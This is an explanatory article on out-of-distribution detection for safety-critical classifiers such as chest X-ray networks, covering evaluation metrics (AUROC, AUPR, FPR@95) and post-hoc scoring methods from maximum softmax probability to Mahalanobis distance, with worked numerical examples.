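# Out-of-distribution detection for safety-critical classifiers: scores, benchmarks and failures

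## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is it measured?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one class from a fixed list. A classifier assigns a class to any input of the right format, even one that belongs to no class on the list. A detector computes an OOD score for each input and flags inputs with high scores so that a person or a simpler system can take over. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the name to 2017, though statisticians had worked on related problems for decades.

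### From an image to a flag

Hospital staff still label and file many X-ray images by hand. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2022) describes how, when a patient has several body parts X-rayed, a labelling mistake can send an image of a knee to a program that looks for lung disease. If the hospital uses that program to sort the radiologists' queue by urgency, a confident false finding on the knee can delay a patient with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The team trained CheXnet, a widely used chest X-ray network, on about 78,000 chest images and then tested it on X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts. It rejected none of them and reported lung disease in all of them. The lack of rejections is partly due to the set-up, since a classifier without a detector cannot reject an image, but the set-up does not explain the false findings.

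CheXnet computes a separate probability for each finding, because one patient can have several. It could therefore have returned a low value for every disease. Most classifiers choose exactly one class, and for them even that way out is missing. Such a network processes an image layer by layer. The activations just before the last layer are its features, a vector that summarises what the network has extracted from the image. The last layer turns the features into logits, one raw number per class, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

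p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

These probabilities always sum to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the largest. The formula has no term for "none of these", and it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a three-class network produces the logits 10, 6 and 5 for a chest image and 2, −2 and −3 for a knee image. Each logit is 8 lower for the knee, so the evidence for every class is much weaker, but the top class gets 98% in both cases because the differences are the same.

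The exponential function makes this worse by turning a modest gap between logits into near-certainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits and measured an average confidence of 91%. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compare two individual images on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as trucks and birds. The network gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. Ordinary training does not prevent this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog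 if it happens to share the features that separate the two animals.

A detector added to the classifier uses a scoring function S to give each input x a number S(x), and flags x when S(x) is at least a threshold λ. This is the notation of *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a shared benchmark for the field. Inputs below the threshold keep the class that the classifier gave them. The score can be computed from the classifier's softmax output, logits or features. The standard baseline uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which tends to be lower for outliers than for in-distribution inputs, even when it is high for both.

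The system's designers decide what happens after a flag. The chest program could withhold its finding and return the knee image to the staff. Yang and colleagues give the example of a car that warns its driver and hands over control. A system can also continue under a more conservative policy, which for a driverless car might mean slowing down and stopping. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) mention this option alongside human intervention in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) stress that engineers have to plan the response when they design the system, because a flag is useless unless the system can raise an alert and hand over to a person or another system.

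### What counts as out of distribution

Zhang and colleagues propose a definition of OOD because earlier papers, including the founding ones, never gave one. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if the two hardly overlap. More precisely, for any fraction below 1, some region of the space of inputs and labels must hold more than that fraction of the distribution's probability and practically none of the training distribution's. Their example is a labeled photograph of a car, compared with a collection of animal photographs. Read literally, the definition would also cover a dog photograph blurred in a way that no training photograph was, but Zhang and colleagues count it as ID because "dog" is on the list of classes.

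The blurred dog is an example of covariate shift, where the input looks different but its correct label is still one of the known classes. In semantic shift, the content changes and the input belongs to none of the known classes. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) give medical examples of both in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*. They trained networks on frontal chest X-rays showing ten conditions and held back four others, including pneumothorax. An image of a held-back condition is a semantic shift. A blurred image, or one taken from the side, is a covariate shift, because the disease in it may well be one the network was trained on. A change of view can look minor, but Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) warn in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* that it can lead to diagnostic errors.

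For driving, Hodge and colleagues describe a vision system that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night, which is a covariate shift, and a sign recogniser built for Europe that meets a Chinese traffic sign. If the sign has no counterpart among the classes the recogniser learned, the shift is semantic. (Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" more broadly, to include changes in what an existing label means.)

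Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Most want it to leave such inputs alone, since a good classifier should still recognise a dog through some blur, and a detector that flagged every change of lighting would be a nuisance. Yang and colleagues allow an exception for high-risk uses such as medical image classification, where the developers may want predictions only for images just like the training data. To cover both cases, they suggest defining OOD inputs as those to which the model cannot, or should not, extend its predictions. Whoever deploys the system therefore decides part of what counts as OOD. For example, a side-view X-ray is OOD for a hospital that validated its program only on frontal views, but not for one whose program is supposed to handle both.

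Outliers that resemble the training data are called near-OOD and are hard to detect, while those that plainly differ from it are called far-OOD. For a chest X-ray classifier, a frontal chest X-ray showing a disease absent from the training data is near-OOD, and a wrist X-ray or an MRI scan is far-OOD. For the European sign recogniser, the Chinese sign would be near-OOD, and a patch of foliage that an earlier stage of the software had mistaken for a sign would be far-OOD.

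The line between near and far OOD is partly a convention. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues drew it by content, counting photographs of other objects as near and digits, textures and landscapes as far. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, they found no clear line by content and instead sorted the outlier sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Poor results on ImageNet's near-OOD sets are therefore partly due to how those sets were chosen.

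Anomaly detection and open-set recognition share much of this vocabulary. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single group, so it needs no classifier. In factory inspection, for example, it looks for defects on one product. Open-set recognition has the same task as OOD detection, which is to classify the known classes and reject the rest. Its researchers usually split one dataset's classes into known and unknown, while OOD researchers take the unknowns from a second dataset. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) conclude that the boundary between open-set recognition and OOD detection has in effect disappeared.

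### AUROC and errors at a fixed threshold

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag an ID input, which wastes someone's time or stops a car unnecessarily, or it can accept an outlier, which lets a meaningless classification through. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more outliers pass. To test a detector, researchers run it on ID inputs and outliers and measure how well its scores separate the two.

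The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of ID inputs flagged, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counted as half. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, that rates 80% to 90% as good and anything above 90% as excellent.

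Ten invented scores are enough to work through the calculation.

| Group | OOD scores |
|---|---|
| ID inputs | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.70 |
| Outliers | 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90 |

Five outliers and five ID inputs make 25 pairs. The outliers at 0.80 and 0.90 each score higher than all five ID inputs, which gives 10 pairs in the right order. The outliers at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65 each score higher than four, which gives another 12. The AUROC is 22/25, or 88%.

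Now suppose a hospital wants the detector to accept at least 95% of proper images. With only five ID inputs, that means accepting all five, so the threshold must be 0.70, and the detector flags only scores above it. Three of the five outliers score below the threshold, so the detector misses 60% of them even though its AUROC is 88%.

If the hospital tolerated a false alarm on the one unusual ID image, which scored 0.70, it could lower the threshold to 0.20 and catch every outlier. A working system uses a single threshold, but the AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, including many that no hospital would accept.

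FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures the error at one such threshold. In the version used here, it is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Published results show the same gap as the invented ones. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested the MSP baseline on a CIFAR-10 network, with cropped photographs from another collection as outliers. The AUROC was 95.3%, excellent on the rough scale, but the FPR@95 was 34.7%. Liu and colleagues tested the same baseline on a different CIFAR-10 network and measured an average AUROC of 90.9% and an average FPR@95 of 51% over six outlier sets.

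The two measures can rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues used house numbers as outliers, the baseline had a slightly higher AUROC than their energy score (91.9% against 91.0%) but accepted more of the outliers (48.5% against 35.6%).

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, also object that AUROC does not measure how far apart the scores of the two test sets are. An AUROC of 100% shows that some threshold separates the sets, but the gap between them may be so narrow that a small error in setting the threshold ruins the result.

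### AUPR and the choice of the positive group

The third common measure is the AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. When outliers are the group to find, recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers. A common way to estimate the area is to lower the threshold, record the precision each time the detector catches another outlier, and average those values. For the ten scores above, the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, so the AUPR is about 88%.

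One could equally treat the ID inputs as the group to find, so that precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID. From the lowest score up, the precisions at the five ID inputs are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5/8, which average to an AUPR of 92.5%. The AUROC is 88% for either choice of group, because swapping the groups and reversing the scores keeps every correctly ranked pair correctly ranked.

The two versions of AUPR can differ much more on real data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a text classifier on 15 newsgroup topics and used five other topics as outliers. The AUROC was 75%, while the AUPR was 92% with ID texts as the group to find and 45% with outliers as that group. A detector that guesses at random gets an AUPR roughly equal to the chosen group's share of the test set, so neither AUPR means much without that baseline, which was 84% for ID texts and 16% for outliers.

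The AUPR therefore changes with the ratio of ID inputs to outliers in the test set. If each of the five ID inputs in the worked example occurred ten times, the AUROC would stay at 88%, but the AUPR for outliers would fall to 57%. *What Information Matters?* (2026) recommends AUPR when outliers are rare and the AUROC can look too optimistic.

Statisticians call the group to find "positive", and OOD researchers have never agreed on which group that is. The choice changes the meaning of FPR@95 altogether:

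- With ID inputs as positive, the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of outliers accepted. Liang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use this version, as does *In or Out?* (2023), a study of ImageNet benchmarks.
- With outliers as positive, the threshold catches 95% of outliers, and FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs flagged. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich use this version, and so do Zhang and colleagues in OpenOOD v1.5.

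In the worked example, FPR@95 is 60% in the first version. In the second, the detector has to catch all five outliers, so it must flag every input that scores 0.50 or higher. That includes one in five ID inputs, so FPR@95 is 20%.

FPR@95 figures from different papers can be misleading when compared, because papers differ in which errors they count. For the MSP baseline on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich report an average of 34.9%, which is the rate of false alarms (ID inputs flagged as OOD). Liu and colleagues report 51.0%, which is the rate of missed outliers (OOD inputs accepted as ID). The two papers also use different outlier sets, so these figures do not show that the baseline did worse in the later one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues pointed out the mismatch in 2023 and found that some papers do not state which rate they report. The split has persisted, with *Out-of-distribution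 detection in 3D applications* (2025) and *What Information Matters?* both counting flagged ID inputs.

In the sections below, a higher score means a more unfamiliar input, so signs are reversed for papers that use the opposite convention. FPR@95 is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Some sources instead report the share of ID inputs flagged when 95% of outliers are caught, and the text describes that figure in words without calling it FPR@95.

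## How do scores based on the classifier's output work?

The simplest OOD scores use values the classifier already computes, namely its logits and the softmax probabilities derived from them. Researchers call these scores post-hoc because they work on an already trained classifier.

### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the baseline in 2016. For an input x with class probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the score is

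S(x) = −max_k p_k

where the minus sign makes a low top probability count as a high OOD score.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score even though they found 91% confidence on random noise and concluded that the top probability is a poor measure of how far to trust a single prediction. The score can still work because a detector only needs to rank inputs. If outliers typically get 90% and ID inputs 99%, a threshold between the two separates them, even if both figures are inflated.

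They tested the idea on images, text and speech. The table gives some of their results, along with the average top probability that each network assigned to the outliers.

| Training data | Outliers | AUROC | Average top probability on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| Handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
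| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newspaper text | Blog posts | 61% | 93% |

The network trained on digits classified other handwritten characters with 86% confidence, yet the score still distinguished them well from digits. The score did worst on blog posts, which resemble newspaper prose more closely than tweets do. Its AUROC there was 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

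Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the top probability to find in-distribution inputs that the network misclassified, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10. A low top probability can therefore mean that an input is unfamiliar or just hard to classify, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes more broadly from the paper that a classifier's p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, can be enough for useful detection without a model of p(x), the probability of the input itself.

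### ODIN: temperature and a small perturbation

In 2017 Liang and colleagues made two changes to the baseline and called the result ODIN. The first is to divide the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

Training uses a temperature of T = 1, while ODIN often uses T = 1000. The higher temperature makes all the probabilities nearly equal, but it can improve how the score ranks inputs.

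Suppose a network has the classes dog, cat and truck. A dog photograph produces the logits 8, 4 and −6, and an outlier produces 8, 3 and 3. At a softmax temperature of T = 1, the top probability is 0.982 for the dog and 0.987 for the outlier, so the outlier wrongly scores higher. At T = 1000 the values are 0.3353 and 0.3344, so the dog scores higher. At T = 1 the exponential function makes the runner-up almost the only logit that affects the top probability, which lowers the dog's score because the photograph resembles a cat. At a high temperature the exponential is nearly a straight line, so the dog's very low "truck" logit also raises its score.

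Liang and colleagues derived this with a Taylor expansion. At high temperatures the top probability depends mainly on the average gap between the largest logit and the others:

U₁ = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ (z_max − z_k), summed over the other classes

In the example, U₁ is 9 for the dog and 5 for the outlier. The next term in the expansion contains the squared gaps divided by 2T. This term makes detection worse, because ID images tend to have larger squared gaps than outliers with the same U₁. Raising T shrinks the term, and above a temperature of about 100 it is so small that further increases hardly change the results.

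In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) drop the softmax and use the average gap between the largest logit and the others as a score, called LogitGap. They average over only the N highest logits, because the lowest ones overlap heavily between in-distribution inputs and outliers and mostly add noise.

ODIN's second change is to alter the image slightly before scoring it:

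1. Run the image x through the network and find the top class.
2. Compute the gradient of the log of that class's probability with respect to every pixel, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to change to raise the probability.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x; T)).
4. Run x̃ through the network and use its top probability, at temperature T, as the score (with the sign reversed).

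The procedure is adapted from adversarial attacks, which move pixels the opposite way to cause a wrong classification. For a small ε, the log probability rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images than for outliers, even when both start with the same top probability. Changing the pixels therefore raises the top probability more for ID images, which widens the gap between their scores and those of outliers.

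On the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, ODIN cut the FPR@95 for cropped photographs from 34.7% to 4.3%, but with a different CIFAR-10 network and the same outliers, the rate fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. When Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and used the other 20 as outliers, ODIN accepted 81.1% of the outliers, compared with 84.1% for the baseline. Of the three tests, this one most resembles detecting an unlisted disease on an otherwise ordinary X-ray.

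ODIN's good results also depended on images from the outlier sets, which a deployed system would not have. Liang and colleagues used 1,000 images from each set to choose T and ε, then tested on the rest. They argued that the choice of tuning set made little difference. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) criticised the procedure because it produced a separate ε for every outlier set in the benchmark, and proposed a way to choose ε without any outliers. ODIN also needs a second pass through the network and a gradient calculation for every image, which the scores below do not.

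### Maximum logit and energy

The logits (5, 1, 0) and (15, 11, 10), like those of the chest and knee images earlier, differ only in their overall level, which softmax discards. Both give an MSP of about 0.976, and their scores stay equal at any temperature T.

The most direct way to keep the level of the logits is to use the largest one as the score, S(x) = −max_k z_k. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed this because MSP is less reliable when a classifier has many similar classes. Suppose an ImageNet classifier is given a photograph of a familiar dog and assigns three similar breeds the logits 9, 8.5 and 8, with every other class far below. The top probability is only 0.51, so MSP marks the photograph as suspicious. The largest logit is 9, which correctly marks it as familiar.

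On a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC over five outlier sets from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. For real photographs of other kinds of scene, it rose only from 61% to 64%. When the network was trained on ImageNet, the maximum logit did better on textures (87% against 80%) but worse on one type of random noise (79% against 89%). On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little, the two scores were nearly equal (90.2% and 90.1%).

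The maximum logit also suits classifiers that assign several labels to one image, such as CheXnet, which have no softmax. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many objects each, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.3% for the maximum logit. Applying a softmax to the same logits lowered the AUROC by 19.6 points.

The energy score of Liu and colleagues uses all the logits:

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

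The logits (5, 1, 0) have an energy of about −5.02 and (15, 11, 10) an energy of about −15.02. The second input therefore looks much more familiar by energy, although both have the same MSP. The CIFAR-10 photograph and the house number, whose MSP scores were nearly equal, had energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

One identity connects all three scores. The top probability is exp(z_max) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, and taking logarithms gives

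log MSP = z_max − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) = z_max + E(x)

For the first set of logits this is 5 − 5.02, or about −0.02, and for the second it is 15 − 15.02, the same number. The identity also shows that energy and the maximum logit differ only by −log MSP, which is close to zero whenever the classifier is confident and never exceeds log K.

Liu and colleagues use the identity to argue that MSP is the wrong score in principle. ID inputs tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, so the two terms on the right partly cancel, and MSP loses information that each contains. They also call energy "provably aligned" with the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common inputs like x are in the training distribution. Xu and Yang (2026) repeat the phrase in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Any energy function can define a density, p(x)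 = exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. If that density matched the distribution of the training data, ranking inputs by energy would rank them by rarity, and MSP would give a version of the same ranking biased by the extra z_max.

The identity is exact, but the claim about density does not follow from it. The standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding an amount c(x), which can differ between inputs, to all of an input's logits lowers its energy by c(x) but leaves the loss unchanged. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions and still rank inputs by energy in completely different ways, and the loss is no lower for the one whose ranking matches the density.

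Liu and colleagues give a reason to expect low energy on the training data. A training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. Since the correct logit usually dominates the sum of exponentials, this lowers the example's energy. However, the effect fades as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1, and the loss contains no term that raises the energy of inputs outside the training set. (Liu and colleagues add such a term when they fine-tune a network on sample outliers.) Whether outliers end up with higher energy depends on how the network generalises.

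Even an explicit model of the density would not guarantee good detection. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that generative models, which learn to estimate the density of images, can give outliers a high likelihood.

The case for energy is therefore empirical. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the average FPR@95 over six outlier sets from 51.0% to 33.0%, and on CIFAR-100 from 80.4% to 73.6%. But with textures as outliers, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

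Energy and the maximum logit help when an outlier provides weak evidence for every class, as the house number did. They are misleading when an outlier provides strong evidence for several classes at once. Suppose a dog of a breed not on the list produced the logits 9, 8.5 and 8. MSP would flag the input because the top probability is only 0.51. But the energy is about −9.7, lower than the −5.02 of a clear-cut input with logits (5, 1, 0), so the energy score would make the unknown breed appear more familiar. No function of the logits can distinguish this dog from the familiar dog that has the same logits.

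Temperature affects energy and MSP differently. Liu and colleagues tried values of T up to 1000 and found that raising it above 1 made energy worse at detection. This is probably because, as T grows, ranking by energy approaches ranking by the average logit, which is a poor signal. Liang, Hou and colleagues observed that ID inputs and outliers often have similar average logits. Hendrycks and colleagues tried the average logit as a score on PASCAL VOC, another collection of images with several labels each, and got an AUROC of 47.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

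### Changing the activations first: ReAct, ASH and SCALE

The last layer computes the logit for a class by multiplying each feature by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant called the bias. A few abnormally large features can therefore produce a large logit for an input that doesn't resemble any class. Three related methods edit the features before the network computes the logits, then usually apply the energy score.

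Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, compared the features of ImageNet photographs with those of outliers in a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The average activation was nearly the same for every unit on ImageNet photographs. On outliers it varied much more, with sharp peaks in some units. ReAct removes the peaks:

1. Run ID images through the network and choose a cap c, usually the value that 90% of their activations fall below.
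2. For a new input, replace every activation above c with c.
3. Compute the logits from the capped features, and the energy from those logits.

On four sets of outliers (plants, textures and two collections of scenes), ReAct reduced the energy score's average FPR@95 from 58.4% to 31.4%. The rate depended heavily on the cap, rising to 44.6% at the 99th percentile and 74.6% at the 65th, which is worse than with no cap. Sun and colleagues selected the 90th percentile using images of random noise, so they did not need realistic outliers for tuning. Capping also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by classifying accepted images with their uncapped features.

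ASH, short for activation shaping, removes the small activations instead of trimming the large ones. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take a percentile of each input's own activations, so the method needs no statistics from the training data. They set everything below that percentile to zero, often 90% of the features, and then treat the rest in one of three ways:

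- ASH-P leaves the surviving activations as they are.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen so that their sum equals the sum of all activations before pruning.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(Q/Q_p), where Q is the sum of all activations and Q_p is the sum of the survivors.

On the same ImageNet test, ASH-P had an average FPR@95 of 50.3%, compared with 22.7% for ASH-B and 22.8% for ASH-S. Djurisic and colleagues had no explanation for these results and asked other researchers to find one.

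Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* that the multiplication improves detection but the pruning harms it. Their method, SCALE, computes the same factor exp(Q/Q_p) but applies it to every activation without pruning any.

In a small example, an ID input has the features 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and an outlier has the features 2.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. For simplicity, the top logit equals the sum of the features, with no bias. ReAct caps features at 1, and the other methods treat the two largest features as the survivors.

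| Treatment | Top logit, ID input | Top logit, outlier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| ReAct | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| ASH-P | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| ASH-S | 15.6 | 11.4 |
| SCALE | 32.8 | 15.2 |

Without any changes to their activations, the ID input and the outlier look equally familiar. ReAct lowers only the outlier's logit, by capping its peak activation. Pruning removes more from the ID input, whose activations are spread evenly, so the outlier then looks more familiar than the ID input. Scaling has the opposite effect. The two largest activations make up less than half of the ID input's total but three quarters of the outlier's, so the scaling factor is 8.2 for the ID input and 3.8 for the outlier. ASH-S both prunes and scales, while SCALE leaves out the harmful pruning.

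Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the activations follow a normal distribution with negative values set to zero and that the ratio of their mean to their standard deviation is higher for ID inputs than for outliers. In their ImageNet experiments, scaling improved the AUROC as the percentile rose to 85, while pruning alone lowered it. They also point out that multiplying all features by the same number preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted class does not change. This is guaranteed only if the biases are zero, because SCALE does not multiply them, but small biases will rarely change the predicted class.

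The explanation fits some of the evidence but conflicts with the original ASH results, in which pruning alone improved on plain energy (50.3% of outliers accepted against 58.4%). Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, checked the assumption about the ratio on the four main test set-ups of the OpenOOD benchmark and found that it failed in three. SCALE reduced the AUROC from 90.0% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10 but beat plain energy in the other three set-ups. The assumption was false in at least two of those three, so the theory cannot be the full explanation.

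ASH-S and SCALE have a more basic problem with many newer networks, because the factor exp(Q/Q_p) makes sense only if no activation is negative. ResNets set negative activations to zero, but vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, do not. Negative activations can make Q tiny or negative, and then the factor no longer measures how evenly the activations are spread. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, ASH-S had an AUROC of 22.7%, so a random outlier was scored as more familiar than a random ID input about three times out of four. SCALE reached 68.6%, below the 72.4% of plain energy.

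Guglielmo and Masana propose a different mechanism, called RAS, that works with activations of either sign. They sort the activations of each ID image by size and average them across images at each rank, which gives a typical largest value, a typical second-largest value and so on. For a new input, RAS keeps the order of the units but replaces their values with these typical ones, so the unit with the largest activation gets the typical largest value. Every input then has the same set of activation values, and the logits depend only on the order of the units. SCALE relies on how the total activation is distributed among the units, and RAS removes that information.

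RAS raised the AUROC on the vision transformer to 81.5%. On the ImageNet ResNet-50 it reached 86.6%, compared with 84.0% for the plain energy score and 90.4% for SCALE. The distribution of activation values therefore helps detection in one network but causes errors in another.

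## How do scores based on distance between features work?

Logits are weighted sums of the features, so any score computed from them misses part of what the features contain. Distance-based scores instead compare an input's features directly with those of the training images. An input counts as unfamiliar if its features are far from those of every training image.

### The Mahalanobis score

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) models the features of each class as a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together.

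The justification comes from Bayes' rule. If π_c is the share of inputs that belong to class c, the probability of class c given the features f is proportional to

π_c · exp(−½ (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c))

Multiplying out the product gives a term, −½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f, that is the same for every class and cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. What remains in the exponent is

(Σ⁻¹μ_c)ᵀ f − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

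which is a set of weights times the features plus a constant, exactly the form of a logit. Gaussian features with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier, and Lee and colleagues reason that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian too.

The converse does not follow, because any other function of f could replace the cancelled term without changing the class probabilities. The energy score need not match the density of the training data for the same reason.

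Fitting the model takes one pass over the training set, with N images in total and N_c in class c:

μ_c = (1/N_c) · Σᵢ f(xᵢ), summed over the images of class c

Σ = (1/N) · Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μ_yᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − μ_yᵢ)ᵀ, summed over all images, where yᵢ is the class of image i

The OOD score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

S(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ makes the distance depend on how much the training features vary in each direction. Suppose a class has mean zero and two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.25. The squared distance is then f₁²/4 + f₂²/0.25. The point (4, 0) is two standard deviations from the mean, which is not unusual, and has a squared distance of 4. The point (0, 2) is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, but it is four standard deviations away and has a squared distance of 16.

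Lee and colleagues checked the model by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean. This matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. The means and covariance evidently capture what separates the classes, but the check used only in-distribution images, so it gives little evidence about the regions where outliers fall.

### Combining many layers

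Early layers of a network respond to texture and colour, and Lee and colleagues found that distances computed there often detected outliers better than distances in the last layer. They therefore built a version that uses several layers, which benchmarks list as MDSEns:

1. Average each channel of a layer's output over the whole image, so that every layer yields one feature vector.
2. Estimate class means and a shared covariance for each layer.
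3. For a new image, find the nearest class mean in a layer and shift every pixel by a small ε in the direction that reduces the distance. This is ODIN's perturbation applied to a different score.
4. Compute the layer's distance again from the altered image.
5. Add up the distances of all layers, each with its own weight.

The weights come from a logistic regression trained to distinguish ID images from outliers, so the method needs examples of outliers. In the main experiments, these examples came from the same dataset as the test outliers and were also used to choose ε. The results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as outliers, show how much each addition contributed.

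| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Last layer, altered pixels | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| All layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| All layers, altered pixels | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The complete method beat ODIN on every combination of network, training set and outliers that Lee and colleagues tried in 2018. The plain last-layer distance, which needs no outliers, did worse than ODIN in this test.

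Because real outliers might not be available for tuning, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiments using adversarial images instead, which are ID images altered to fool the classifier. The method still beat ODIN, and its performance fell only slightly for most combinations of network and datasets. But for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on house numbers fell from 98.4% to 84.4%, and the FPR@95 rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. The AUROC on photographs of scenes fell from 98.2% to 82.3%. Part of the method's 2018 success on CIFAR-100 therefore depended on tuning with the kind of outliers used in the test.

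### Relative Mahalanobis: subtracting a background distance

The last-layer distance has particular trouble with near-OOD inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced this to the way the distance adds up. Along the eigenvectors of Σ, a set of perpendicular directions in which the features vary independently, the squared distance is

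Σ_d (l_d² / λ_d)

where l_d is how far the input lies from the class mean in direction d and λ_d is the variance in that direction. Dividing by the variance puts all directions on an equal footing, whether or not they help to tell a known class from an unknown one.

In a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as outliers, the outliers lay further out than in-distribution images along the 120 feature directions with the largest variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, but those directions still made up a large part of the total distance and obscured the difference.

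Ren and colleagues fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the classes, and subtract the distance to it:

S(x) = min_c [MD_c(x) − MD₀(x)]

Here MD_c is the squared distance to class c and MD₀ is the squared distance to this background Gaussian. In directions that do not separate the classes, the two Gaussians are nearly identical, so their contributions cancel.

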